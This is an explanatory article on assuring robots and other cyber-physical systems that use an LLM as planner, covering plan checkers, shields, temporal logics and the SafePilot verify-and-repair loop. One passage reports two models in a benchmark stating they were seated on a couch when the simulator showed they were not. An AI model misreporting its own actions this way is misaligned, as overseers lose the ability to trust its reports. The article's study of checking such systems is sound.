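# Assuring cyber-physical systems that plan with a large language model

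## Language models as planners for physical machines, and what assurance means

A cyber-physical system (CPS), such as a robot arm, self-driving car, drone or automated laboratory, uses software to control a physical process. Sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, software computes a response, and actuators such as motors and valves carry it out. Because a software error in a CPS can cause a collision, engineers have long required evidence that the machine will behave safely before deploying it.

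Since about 2022, researchers have been using large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, as the planner in that software. A person types an instruction, the LLM generates a list of actions, and the machine carries them out. Because an LLM generates text by sampling what is likely, its plan can be impossible or dangerous. Assurance means establishing when people may rely on such a machine despite this risk.

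### Layers of control

A CPS usually has layers of control that run at different speeds. At the top, a planner chooses symbolic actions such as "open the fridge". Below it, controllers turn each action into motion, correcting joint angles or wheel speeds many times a second. Both layers receive sensor readings, which the controllers use to stay on course and the planner uses to check whether the last action worked.

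Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of LLMs in control systems, describe the LLM as a slow supervisor that issues new settings every few seconds or minutes, above a control law that runs at millisecond rates. Without the terms for networks of machines, their control law reads

u(t) = κ(x(t); θₖ) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Here x is the state of the machine, u the command to the actuators, κ the fixed controller, and θₖ the target, limit or operating mode that the LLM set at its last call. If a call to the LLM times out, the controller keeps the machine steady using the old value of θ. Du and Chan argue that if the fast loop tolerates bounded disturbances, and the LLM's errors very probably stay within a bound, the machine's motion stays close to the intended motion. They call this a design template and say it is not a theorem.

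The argument suits numerical settings. If a target speed is wrong by 0.2 metres per second, a control engineer can work out the effect. It is much less clear how to measure the size of the error when a plan leaves out the step of opening a fridge. An arm with excellent controllers will also carry out a wrong plan steadily, so the stability of the lower layer does not show that the plan was good.

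### Assistant or decision-maker

How much this matters depends on the LLM's job. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish systems that use the LLM as an "assistant" from those that use it as the "brain". An assistant interprets images, processes data or talks with the user, while other components make the decisions. DriveGPT4, for instance, takes driving video and produces text about what the vehicle is doing. A brain decides what the machine does next, as in DiLu, where an LLM produces the sequence of actions for a car. The survey calls both kinds "LLM-enabled CPS". Below, the term means only a CPS whose high-level plan is written by an LLM, because a mistake in that plan can cause the machine to move incorrectly.

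The reasons for using an LLM as the planner are mostly practical. With a conventional planner, designers write an algorithm for a class of tasks and try to foresee the situations it will meet, and users have to phrase their commands in a form it accepts. An LLM accepts ordinary language, and a new task needs a new prompt instead of new code. In one of the survey's examples, an LLM writes and runs the operating scripts for a liquid-handling robot in a biology laboratory, so researchers don't have to program them themselves.

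### What goes wrong in a plan

Suppose a household robot is told to "wash the potato, then put it on the table", and the potato is in the fridge. A sound plan is to go to the fridge, open it, pick up the potato, close the fridge, go to the sink, wash the potato, go to the table and put it down. If the LLM leaves out "open the fridge", the closed door blocks the gripper. The action "pick up the potato" then lacks its precondition, which is a condition that must be true before the machine can carry out the action. If the plan puts the potato on the table before washing it, the robot can carry out every action, but the order is wrong. The LLM may also send the robot to a fridge when the kitchen doesn't have one.

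The closed fridge example comes from *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which placed a rule-based checker of about 250 lines between an LLM and a simulated household robot. With four open-weight models on 38 tasks, the checker stopped 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold. These models were small enough to fit on a robot's own computer, but larger models skip steps too. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a benchmark for service robots, a manual review of Claude Sonnet 4.6's apparent successes without prompt chaining found that many lacked required intermediate steps, although they had passed the format checks.

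*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested how often twelve models from 2024 and 2025 invented objects when a task did not match the scene. The models had to turn an instruction into formal goals for a planner. On ordinary prompts in one simulated home, 1% of the objects GPT-4o mentioned were not there. When the researchers swapped the scene for an unrelated one, so that everything the task needed was missing, the figure rose to 36.8%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 2.1% to 14.4%. Larger models generally invented fewer objects, but an output without invented objects could still be wrong. When asked to turn on a washing machine that was not in the room, one model set the goal of turning on the shower.

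Those models are now old. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 157 simulated planning tasks, counting a task as solved only if every required condition held at the end. OpenAI's Astra solved 80.3%, Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Anthropic's Fable 63.7%, while the three open-weight models solved between 19% and 31%. The models could react to feedback during a task, so these are not success rates for plans written in full beforehand. The remaining failures look like the earlier ones. One model cleaned a bar of soap but placed it in the bathtub when the task required the basin of the bathtub. In another task, the same model and Gemini 4 Argon each issued the command to sit on a couch, reported being seated and stopped, but the simulator's check found that they were not seated.

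### Assurance and its tools

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system meets its requirements. The evidence can be a proof, a set of test runs or a record of operation. A specification states a requirement precisely enough for a program to check whether it is met. Some specifications concern a single step ("pick up an object only if its container is open"), while others concern the order or timing of steps over a whole run ("wash before serving"). Different logics suit the two kinds.

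Verification determines whether a plan or other component satisfies its specification, and a plan can be verified before the machine moves. Monitoring uses sensor data to make a similar check while the machine is running. A monitor on its own can only raise an alarm, so enforcement adds the power to intervene. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe two forms of enforcement in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A shield rejects or alters individual actions that would take the system out of a safe region. A switch transfers control from the learned component to a simpler, verified controller, which may do no more than brake or hover. They also warn that some properties engineers can verify at the design stage cannot be monitored later, because they depend on future behaviour or on quantities that no sensor measures.

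### Why the output gets the check

Proving once that the LLM always plans correctly would be simpler, but LLMs are far larger than the neural networks in existing safety proofs. Zheng and colleagues, for example, point to verified safety properties of a learned emergency braking controller, analysed together with a model of the vehicle. The survey by Xu and colleagues gives 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, against about 62 million for YOLOv3, a well-known network for detecting objects in images.

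The lack of a specification is probably a deeper obstacle to proving a language model correct than its size, because nobody can write down the correct response to every instruction a person might give. A single plan is much easier to check. It is a finite sequence of symbolic actions with defined preconditions and effects, so an ordinary program can step through it. The checker that Bui and colleagues built took a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Compiler engineers have used the same approach, called translation validation, in which they check each translated program against its source instead of proving the translator correct.

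With this arrangement, an unreliable LLM causes retries, and a bad plan gets through only if something else is also wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating "capability" from "authority". The learned component proposes plans, but its power to move the machine depends on conditions that other software checks. Their paper is a research agenda and offers arguments more than measurements, but its reasoning is convincing. The arrangement still has limits, since each check covers one plan, the retries may run out before any plan passes, and assurance now depends entirely on the checker, the specification and the description of the world. When Bui and colleagues tried their checker on an independent benchmark, it removed redundant steps but did not change the share of plans that achieved the goal. The rules covered preconditions, and a plan can satisfy all of them while pursuing the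 wrong goal.

### From instruction to measured result

Between a person's words and the machine's effect on the world lie six links, and a fault can enter at each.

| Link | In the potato task | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Wash the potato, then put it on the table" | The person omits a wish that seems obvious |
| Formula | The potato is not on the table until the robot has washed it | The formula differs from what the person meant |
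| Model of the world | The potato is in the fridge; the fridge is closed | The potato is in a drawer |
| Plan | Open the fridge, pick up the potato, and so on | An action is missing or out of order |
| Motion | The path of the wheels and the arm | The arm cannot reach the shelf |
| Measured result | The camera shows a potato on the table | The camera mistakes an onion for the potato |

Every guarantee covers only part of this chain and depends on assumptions about the rest. A program can check the plan against the formula, using the model of the world, and show that the plan has the robot wash the potato before serving it. If the potato is actually in a drawer, that result is still logically correct, but the robot comes back with nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each component to have explicit assumptions and guarantees, so that engineers can check whether one component's guarantees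 satisfy the next one's assumptions.

The later links need separate evidence. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tasks, a model brought the gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of its requested position above a sphere, but four later checks still showed that the gripper was not holding the sphere. Strictly, end-to-end assurance would cover everything from the instruction to the machine's motion, but papers often use the phrase for something narrower. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026), for example, claims end-to-end assurance for a framework whose verifier compares symbolic plans with formulas.

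### From a 2024 poster to the work of 2026

SafePilot grew out of a two-page poster that Xu, Liu and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the US Air Force Research Laboratory presented at a conference on cyber-physical systems in Hong Kong in May 2024. *Poster Abstract* proposes a loop in which an LLM writes formulas for a task's requirements and experts review them. The LLM then writes a plan, and conventional tools check it and return any errors. The loop ends when a plan passes or the number of attempts reaches a limit.

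The worked example is a route for a driver, with GPT-4 as the planner. The map has seven cities, A to G, and six roads: A-B, B-C, A-E, E-D, B-F and F-G. The driver starts in A and must reach G, having visited C and D first. In temporal logic the visiting rule is

G(g → (c ∧ d))

where the capital G means "always" and the small letters mean that the driver has already visited the city in question. GPT-4's first route went from A to B and from B to C, and then continued from B, where the driver no longer was. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, caught the invalid step. The second route repaired the gap by driving back from C to B, but never visited D, and SPOT, a tool for temporal logic, rejected it. The third route passed both checks.

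That third route has eleven legs, but nine are enough if the driver visits D before C (A-E-D-E-A-B-C-B-F-G). Neither tool flagged the extra legs, because no formula required a short route. The guarantee is that the plan satisfies the formula, assuming the map is correct. Expert reviewers check that the formula matches the original wording. No car drove the route. One successful example shows that the loop can work, but it is little evidence of how often it does.

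Work in 2026 has extended the loop in several ways. SafePilot (March 2026) adds a way to split hard tasks into smaller ones. *EvoPlan* (2026) applies a constraint to measurements of the robot and its environment during execution, which brings in the last link of the chain. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether any physically feasible motion exists for a plan. In their opening example, an LLM has a robot arm start unloading two trucks while the trucks are still driving. However, in October 2026 Zheng and colleagues still listed it as an open research problem to build verified planners of this kind with assurance that scales across the boundaries between learned, symbolic and physical components.

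## Two kinds of specification: conditions on each step and conditions over time

The 2024 poster needed two checking tools because it had two kinds of requirements. "Drive only where a road exists" is an attribute-based specification, a condition on one state or one action. A checker needs only the map and the driver's current city to evaluate the drive from B to C. "Visit C and D before G" is a temporal specification, a condition on order or timing. A checker also needs a record of the cities already visited to evaluate the drive from F to G.

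Researchers usually write step conditions in first-order logic and order conditions in linear temporal logic. This pairing is convenient but largely habitual, since a rule about order becomes a condition on a single state if the state's description includes a list of the cities visited so far.

### The planning problem

The poster's six roads connect the cities in a line, D-E-A-B-F-G, with C on a side road from B. Every road is two-way. In SafePilot, Xu and colleagues keep the map, the start in A and the visiting rule, but the driver now has to reach F as well as G. They define a planning problem by six parts. Some of their symbols are also city names, so the table uses longer symbols.

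| Part | Meaning | On the road map |
|---|---|---|
| S | The finite set of states | The driver's current city and the cities reached so far |
| Act | The symbolic actions | Drive from one city to another |
| T | The transition function, which gives the state after an action | Driving from A to B puts the driver in B and adds B to the cities reached |
| s₀ | The initial state | In A, with only A reached |
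| S_goal | The goal states | Every state in which the driver has reached F and G |
| Con | Further constraints | C and D before G |

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. It takes the driver through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The plan solves the problem if each action's preconditions are true in the state before it, every state along the way satisfies the constraints, and the last state is a goal state.

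The driver can't be in F and G at the same time, so the state has to include the cities reached so far. Xu and colleagues therefore give their planner an initial state with two facts, "at A" and "reached A", and the goal "reached F and reached G". The driver's position changes with every leg, but a "reached" fact stays true once it becomes true.

### Checking a single step

First-order logic (FOL) describes objects and the relations between them, using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" together with the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). The road rule becomes

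∀x ∀y (Drive(x, y) → At(x) ∧ Road(x, y))

This means that for any two cities x and y, if the driver's next action is to drive from x to y, then the driver is in x and a road joins the two. The seven cities form 42 ordered pairs, and the six roads make 12 of them legal drives. The formula stays the same if someone adds a city, because only the list of roads changes.

Z3 takes a set of formulas and looks for a way to make them all true at once. It handles first-order logic extended with theories such as arithmetic. To check one leg of a route, a program gives Z3 the list of roads, the driver's current city, the proposed action and the rule. Suppose the driver is in C and the plan's next action is to drive from B to F. The rule requires the driver to be in B, which contradicts being in C, so Z3 reports that the formulas can't all be true, and the checker rejects the step.

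For a map this small, looking up each drive in a table of 12 entries would work just as well. A solver is more useful when a rule has to cover many objects. Xu and colleagues also use Z3 for a robot arm that stacks blocks. Their rule for "pick up" requires that the block is on the table with nothing on top of it before the action, that it is in the gripper afterwards, and that nothing has changed for any other block. Without this last condition, the solver could accept a plan in which an unrelated stack rearranges itself while the arm lifts block 5.

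### Temporal operators on a finite plan

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. A route with n legs has n + 1 positions, numbered 0 to n. At each position, some propositions, such as "the driver is in C", are true and the rest are false. The usual symbols for LTL's operators are X, F, G, U and W, but F and G are also cities on this map, so this section uses words instead.

| Formula | Symbol | When it is true at position i |
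|---|---|---|
| next p | X | There is a position i + 1, and p is true there |
| eventually p | F | p is true at i or at some later position |
| always p | G | p is true at i and at every later position, up to the last |
| p until q | U | q is true at some position j, with j ≥ i, and p is true at every position from i up to but not including j |
| p weak until q | W | "p until q" is true, or p stays true up to the last position |

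The first four definitions come from De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a standard reference for LTL on finite sequences. "Until" is easy to get wrong. The paper's formal definition is correct, but its explanation in words swaps p and q.

Computer scientists originally proposed LTL for concurrent programs, and its standard meaning assumes an endless run. Plans end, so *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers specify and check agents' plans, defines a safe plan using the finite version of the logic. This changes what some formulas mean. On an endless run, "always eventually in A" means that the driver keeps returning to A forever. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of 22 reusable formulas for mobile robots, uses this form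 for patrols. On a finite plan, the same formula means only that the driver is in A at the last position, so it no longer specifies a patrol.

"Next" also needs care at the end of a plan, where there is no next position. Suppose the rule is "whenever the driver is in D, the driver is somewhere else at the next position", and a plan ends in D. The definition in the table, often called strong next, is false at the last position, so the plan violates the rule. Weak next is true there, so the plan passes. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* studies another common convention in planning, which treats the last state as repeating forever. The driver then stays in D, so the plan fails. This convention and the finite definitions can give different results only for formulas that contain "next", so the choice doesn't matter for the rule about C, D and G.

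### An automaton for the visiting rule

A program can check a plan against an LTL formula by translating the formula into an automaton, a finite state machine that reads the plan one position at a time. *Linear Temporal Logic Satisfaction in Adversarial Environments using Secure Control Barrier Certificates* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2019) defines the automaton by five parts: a set of states, an alphabet of possible inputs, a transition function, an initial state and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a sequence if the last input leaves it in an accepting state. Every LTL formula on finite sequences has an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula.

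For "C and D before G", the inputs are the cities in the order the driver passes through them. Five states are enough.

| Current state | Input C | Input D | Input G | Input A, B, E or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (initial) | C only | D only | Failed | Neither |
| C only | C only | Both | Failed | C only |
| D only | Both | D only | Failed | D only |
| Both (accepting) | Both | Both | Both | Both |
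| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The route A-B-C-B-F-G starts with A and B, which leave the automaton in "neither". C moves it to "C only", where it stays through B and F. The last input, G, moves it to "failed", and the automaton rejects the route. Every leg follows a road, so the step check alone would have passed the route.

The automaton also enters "C only" at the third city of the route A-B-C-B-A-E-D-E-A-B-F-G. The route then passes through B, A and E to D, where the automaton moves to "both". No later input can change that state, so the automaton accepts the route when it ends in G. It would also accept A-C-D-G, which jumps between cities that no road joins. The automaton checks only the order of visits, so the road rule has to exclude such jumps.

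The poster's accepted route is valid, but its eleven legs are two more than necessary. A trip to D and back uses the roads A-E and E-D twice each, and a trip to C and back uses B-C twice. Adding those six legs to the three on the direct route from A to G gives the minimum of nine. GPT-4's route visits C before D, so it uses the road between A and B three times instead of once.

The states that the automaton never leaves are also useful for a monitor, which checks a run while it is still in progress. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) describes a logic with three verdicts. A partial run is "true" or "false" if no continuation could change the answer, and "undecided" otherwise. When a driver is in F after visiting only C, the verdict is "undecided" because the driver could still turn back to D. Once the driver enters G, the verdict is permanently "false".

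Xu and colleagues use Spot for this part of the check. Spot's ordinary operators assume endless sequences. Its documentation page, *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics*, explains how to add an end. An extra proposition, "alive", is true throughout the plan and false forever afterwards, and the translation makes each operator look only at the part where "alive" is true. "Not g until (c and d)", for instance, becomes

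alive ∧ (¬g until (alive ∧ c ∧ d)) ∧ (alive until always ¬alive)

The details are easy to get wrong here too. According to the same page, De Giacomo and Vardi's published translation has a typo, and a later paper that corrects the typo leaves out the requirement that "alive" is true at the start.

### Testing the published formula

For the visiting rule, the formula that Xu and colleagues print in SafePilot is

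always (¬g until (c ∧ d))

Whether the formula is correct depends on what the small letters mean. It is correct as Xu and colleagues define them, with each letter meaning "the driver has already reached" the city in question. Suppose the driver has reached both C and D by position j and has not reached G before then. At every position up to j, the "until" condition is true because c and d are both true at j and g is false before it. At every position after j, c and d are still true, so the condition is true immediately. Without the outer "always", "¬g until (c ∧ d)" would therefore accept the same plans.

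Now suppose the letters mean "the driver is there now", which is how Menghi and colleagues define their propositions about location. Then c ∧ d requires the driver to be in C and D at the same time. No route can satisfy that, so a checker would reject every plan, including the good ones. Splitting the formula into "always (¬g until c)" and "always (¬g until d)" doesn't help. At the last position of the plan, the first part requires the driver to be in C and the second requires the driver to be in D. The outer "always" has to go as well:

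(¬g until c) ∧ (¬g until d)

This version is correct for "is there now". It requires a visit to C before any visit to G, and likewise for D. Menghi and colleagues use the same construction to keep a robot out of the office until it has been in the kitchen. They also warn against a formula that looks right but is too permissive, which for the road map would be "eventually (c ∧ eventually g)". The route A-B-F-G-F-B-C-B-F-G satisfies it because the driver goes to C and later to G, even though the driver had already been in G before going to C.

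In practice, a formula that accepts too much is more dangerous than one that rejects everything, because plans pass and nothing seems wrong. A formula that rejects everything makes the planning loop run out of attempts, and somebody will probably look for the reason. Engineers can also catch an impossible formula before planning starts by using a solver to check whether any route satisfies it. No such automatic test shows that a formula is too weak, since only the person who wrote the instruction knows which routes it was supposed to exclude.

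The formula also rejects routes that the instruction "You should have been to C and D before you go to G" may have been meant to allow. A driver who goes from A to B to F and stops there has not gone to G, so most people would say that the driver has broken no rule. But "until" requires its second part to become true at some point, and c ∧ d never does, so the route fails. It passes with weak until, and also with the poster's earlier formula, always (g → (c ∧ d)).

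The difference has no effect on the complete task, because the goal includes G and every successful plan goes there. It could matter in a framework that, like SafePilot, splits up tasks and checks each part against the same rules. If one sub-task is "reach F", the driver would have to visit C and D first under the published formula. With weak until, the automaton's states "neither", "C only" and "D only" are also accepting, and only "failed" is rejecting.

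A human review may not catch this. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understand LTL formulas. Half of a class of 57 students treated "until" as weak until, as did 9 of 11 students in a later round of interviews. Researchers who had used LTL before made this mistake less often, but 28% of the formulas they wrote from English descriptions contained an error. A later survey, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, included people at a symposium on temporal logic over finite sequences, and about a third of the formulas they wrote were wrong.

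### Order as a set of allowed states

Xu and colleagues define the constraints in the planning problem as a set of allowed states. A plan is valid only if every state it visits is in the set. This is natural for a rule such as "never enter E", because the allowed states are all those in which the driver is not in E.

Whether a condition on each step can express a rule about order depends on what a state contains. Suppose a state is only the driver's current city. The accepted route passes through every city on the rejected route, A-B-C-B-F-G, as well as D and E. No set of allowed cities can express the rule, because any set that permits the accepted route must contain all seven cities and therefore also permits the rejected route.

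This difficulty is resolved if the state records which cities the driver has reached. "In G, with C reached and D not reached" is then a separate state, which engineers can leave out of the allowed set. The published road map already records this in its "reached" facts, so the definition by allowed states works there. It would not work for a problem that described only the driver's position.

A general method is to attach the automaton to the planning problem. Each new state is a pair (s, q), where s is the original state and q is the state of the automaton. After an action a, the pair becomes

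(s′, q′), with s′ = T(s, a) and q′ = δ(q, L(s′))

Here δ is the automaton's transition function, and L is a labelling function that gives the propositions true in a state. The allowed pairs are those in which q is not "failed". For the strong "until", the goal must also require q to be an accepting state at the end, because restricting the allowed states cannot guarantee that a particular state is visited.

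On the road map, if s is only the current city, the driver can reach 21 pairs without failing. An ordinary shortest-path search through those pairs finds the nine-leg route. Tracking the history adds few states here because the rule lists only two cities to visit before G. For n such cities, the automaton needs 2ⁿ + 1 states, one for each combination of cities visited and one for failure. That is 5 states for two cities and more than a million for twenty. A program that checks one finished plan can avoid building them all by keeping only a list of the cities visited so far.

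Dai and colleagues also express order as a condition on states in their planner for groups of machines. They use propositions for "this task has begun" and "this task has finished", which stay true once they become true. The rule that an arm must not start unloading a truck before the truck has arrived then becomes "always, if unloading has begun, the drive has finished". The rule doesn't need "until" because the propositions already record which tasks have begun and finished.

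Temporal logic can also refer to the past. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) lists the past operators, including "once", which is true if something holds now or held at an earlier position. With propositions that mean "is there now", the visiting rule becomes "always (g → (once c ∧ once d))". This is close to the English sentence and, like it, places no requirement on a driver who never goes to G. De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) report in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that a logic with only past operators expresses the same properties as LTL on finite sequences. Building an automaton from a past formula takes exponentially less computation than building one from an LTL formula, but translating an existing formula into the past form takes a lot of computation, so whoever writes the rule has to use the past form from the start.

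### Measured quantities and real time

A symbolic plan represents the drive from B to F as one step, but the controllers carry it out as a continuous motion, during which the vehicle may pass too close to something. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express conditions on this motion. Its basic propositions compare measured quantities with numbers, as in "distance ≥ 1 metre", and its operators can have time limits in seconds. In the definition that Dai and colleagues use, "p until q" with the interval [a, b] is true at time t if q becomes true at some moment between t + a and t + b, and p is true from t until that moment. "Eventually within 20 seconds" is a special case of "until".

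STL also has a numerical reading called robustness, which gives the margin by which a run satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For "distance ≥ 1", the robustness at one moment is the distance minus 1. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

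Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from a parked lorry on the road from B to F, and a sensor measures the distance once a second on two runs.

| Time in seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: distance in metres | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | |
| Run 1: distance minus 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Run 2: distance in metres | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | |
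| Run 2: distance minus 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

On the measured values, the first run satisfies "always distance ≥ 1" with 20 centimetres to spare, and the second violates it by 30 centimetres. This margin is more useful than a yes or no. If the sensor's error is always below 20 centimetres, the first run met the condition at every measurement, even if all five readings were too high. A planner can also use the margin to compare two unsafe motions and move towards the less unsafe one.

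The result doesn't cover the time between measurements. If the distance can change by up to 1 metre per second, it could have fallen to 0.75 metres between the readings of 1.2 and 1.3, which would violate the rule. With ten readings a second, it could not fall below 1.15 metres between two neighbouring readings of 1.2. Showing that the whole motion is safe therefore requires a limit on how fast the distance can change, in addition to the readings.

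Robustness can also mislead when a formula combines different units. Suppose a vehicle must keep its distance and stay below 14 metres per second. If it keeps its distance with 0.2 metres to spare and its top speed is 13.9 metres per second, the combined robustness is 0.1, the smaller of the two margins, even though metres and metres per second are not comparable. Engineers usually have to rescale the quantities before combining them. The ordinary definition of robustness also ignores spare time. For the requirement "reach the target within 20 seconds", a vehicle that takes 5 seconds and one that takes 19 get the same score if they stop equally close to the target.

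### Whether LTL can express distances

LTL can express constraints such as a minimum distance to obstacles. Xu and colleagues say that such constraints "cannot be well-expressed in LTL", and give this as one reason for using two logics, but it is wrong as a claim about what is possible. If p stands for "the distance to the nearest obstacle is at least 1 metre", then "always p" is an LTL formula, and it is true of the same sampled runs as the STL formula without its margin. The labelling function makes this possible by turning a measured state into a list of true propositions. Ramasubramanian and colleagues use one to apply LTL to systems whose states are vectors of real numbers.

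Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express a distance limit, but only through a proposition p, such as "the distance is at least 1 metre". The formula contains only the letter p, and the number is in the program that computes p. A reviewer who reads "always p" can't see whether the limit is 1 metre or 10 centimetres, and a new limit requires a new proposition. An LTL tool also treats "at least 2 metres" and "at least 1 metre" as unrelated propositions. This does no harm when the tool checks a recorded run, because the measurements settle both. When the tool searches for a possible run, it may return one in which the first proposition is true and the second is false, unless someone adds a rule that the first implies the second.

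Rules that compare values across time are harder to express. "The distance never shrinks by more than half a metre in one step" compares the current distance with the distance at the next position. No fixed list of true-or-false tests on single states captures this for arbitrary real distances. Engineers could store the previous distance in the state, just as they could record the cities visited, or they could use a richer logic. *LeanLTL* (2025) describes an extension of finite LTL that replaces propositions with formulas from a theory such as arithmetic and allows "next" to apply to the quantities inside them. The rule then becomes "always, next distance ≥ distance − 0.5", with the weak form of "next" at the end of the plan. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, by Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, uses a similar logic whose temporal formulas contain first-order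 conditions.

Xu and colleagues also overstate what LTL can do when they say that it can effectively express deadlines. Plain LTL counts positions, so it can require the driver to reach G within nine legs by nesting "next" nine times. It cannot require arrival within 20 minutes unless every leg takes a known time or another component supplies a proposition such as "20 minutes have passed".

### Where the border lies

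The choice of logic does not mark the border between the two kinds of specification. First-order logic can express order if its quantifiers range over positions in the plan as well as cities:

∀t (At(G, t) → ∃u ∃v (u < t ∧ v < t ∧ At(C, u) ∧ At(D, v)))

In words, for every time t when the driver is in G, there are earlier times u and v when the driver was in C and D respectively. Other LTL rules on finite sequences can also be translated into first-order logic. De Giacomo and Vardi recall a theorem that LTL on finite sequences has exactly the expressive power of first-order logic over positions, their order and the propositions true at each. Z3 could therefore check the visiting rule, and Xu and colleagues use Spot for it as a convenience.

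LTL can also express step conditions. De Giacomo and Vardi write a precondition as "always, if the next action is a, then its precondition is true now". For the road map, this would require a separate formula for each drive, because ordinary LTL cannot express "for all cities". They also point out that LTL can require that an action happens only when its precondition is true, but cannot state that the action is possible whenever the precondition is true. This is because LTL describes what happens in a run, not what else could have happened.

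The rules do differ in how much a checker has to remember. It needs the current state and the next action for the road rule, and one of five values that summarise the past for the visiting rule. Some rules with time limits need more. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a rule that the system must grant every request within one second. A monitor has to store the arrival time of each open request, so its memory use has no limit if the number of requests per second has none. RTLola, the monitoring language Schwenger describes, therefore excludes such rules and offers approximations that need only a fixed amount of memory. This restriction is sensible on an aircraft's computer, because a monitor that runs out of memory in flight cannot protect anyone.

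Rules also differ in when a checker can detect a violation. It can identify the leg that has no road, or the leg on which the driver enters G too early. If the driver must eventually visit D, no single leg breaks the rule, and the checker can tell that the visit is missing only at the end of the plan. Adding history to the state does not change this. A program that checks one proposed action at a time can block a forbidden drive, but it cannot make the driver go to D.

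Including history in the state also requires software to record it, because a camera can show that the vehicle is in G but not that it was in D an hour ago. The guarantee then depends on the record being right. A monitor that restarts with an empty list will stop a driver in F who has already visited both cities. If the software recorded a visit to D that never took place, the monitor will let the driver into G.

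## SafePilot: checking a whole plan and asking for repairs

When a checker rejects a plan, SafePilot, developed by Xu and colleagues, sends the fault back to the LLM and prompts it for a complete new plan. The machine does not move until a plan has passed every check.

### The steps of the loop

The user describes the task in a format close to PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The description lists the objects, the initial state and the goal, but the user can write the rules for the actions in English. SafePilot builds two prompts from this description.

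SafePilot first prompts the LLM to translate the rules into formulas. The LLM writes conditions on single steps in first-order logic, as Python code for Z3, and conditions on the order of steps in LTL. A human expert reviews the formulas, and the LLM tries again until the expert approves them. A program then converts each LTL formula into an automaton. The expert has to approve the formulas only once per task, because they stay the same however many plans the LLM writes.

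In the block-stacking experiments, the LLM gets a lot of help with the translation. The prompt describes each action in sentences that are almost formulas, such as "The block must not be in the hand in state s1". It also contains finished code for two of the four actions, so the LLM only has to write the other two. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well an LLM would translate rules written by an ordinary user.

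The second prompt asks for the plan. It gives background, the permitted actions, one solved example and then the new problem. The LLM must answer in the example's format so that a program can read the plan.

Z3 and Spot then check the plan. If it fails, SafePilot writes another prompt that repeats the plan up to the faulty step and identifies the broken rule. The LLM then plans again from the first step. Xu and colleagues prefer this to continuing from the valid steps, because valid steps can lead to a state from which the goal is unreachable. In the main experiments, the LLM had up to 20 attempts.

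### Six blocks

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. The arm holds one block at a time and can only move a block that has nothing on top of it. It can "pick up" a block from the table or "unstack" one from another block. It can then "put down" the block on the table or "stack" it on another block that has nothing on top.

In the worked example, block 4 is on block 1, which is on block 6. Block 2 is on block 3, and block 5 stands alone. The goal is to have block 1 on block 2, block 5 on block 3 and block 6 on block 4.

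| Step | First plan | Fault | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up 5 | | Unstack 4 from 1 |
| 2 | Stack 5 on 3 | Block 2 is on block 3 | Put down 4 |
| 3 | Unstack 1 from 6 | Block 4 is on block 1 | Unstack 1 from 6 |
| 4 | Pick up 6 | The arm is holding block 1 | Put down 1 |
| 5 | Stack 6 on 4 | | Pick up 6 |
| 6 | Unstack 2 from 3 | | Stack 6 on 4 |
| 7 | Stack 2 on 1 | The goal is 1 on 2 | Unstack 2 from 3 |
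| 8 | | | Put down 2 |
| 9 | | | Pick up 5 |
| 10 | | | Stack 5 on 3 |
| 11 | | | Pick up 1 |
| 12 | | | Stack 1 on 2 |

The feedback repeats the first two steps, marks them as invalid and includes the message "Step 2 violates the precondition of the action stack." It omits which precondition was violated and all the later faults. The second plan corrects all of them, including the reversed order of blocks 1 and 2. Since the feedback didn't include that error, the LLM may simply have done better on its second try.

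The second plan is valid but two steps longer than necessary. Every block except block 3 has to move, and each move takes two steps, so the minimum is ten. The arm can reach the goal in ten steps if it puts blocks 2 and 4 on the table and then moves block 1 directly from block 6 to block 2. The longer plan passes because no formula requires a short one, as with the eleven-leg route on the road map.

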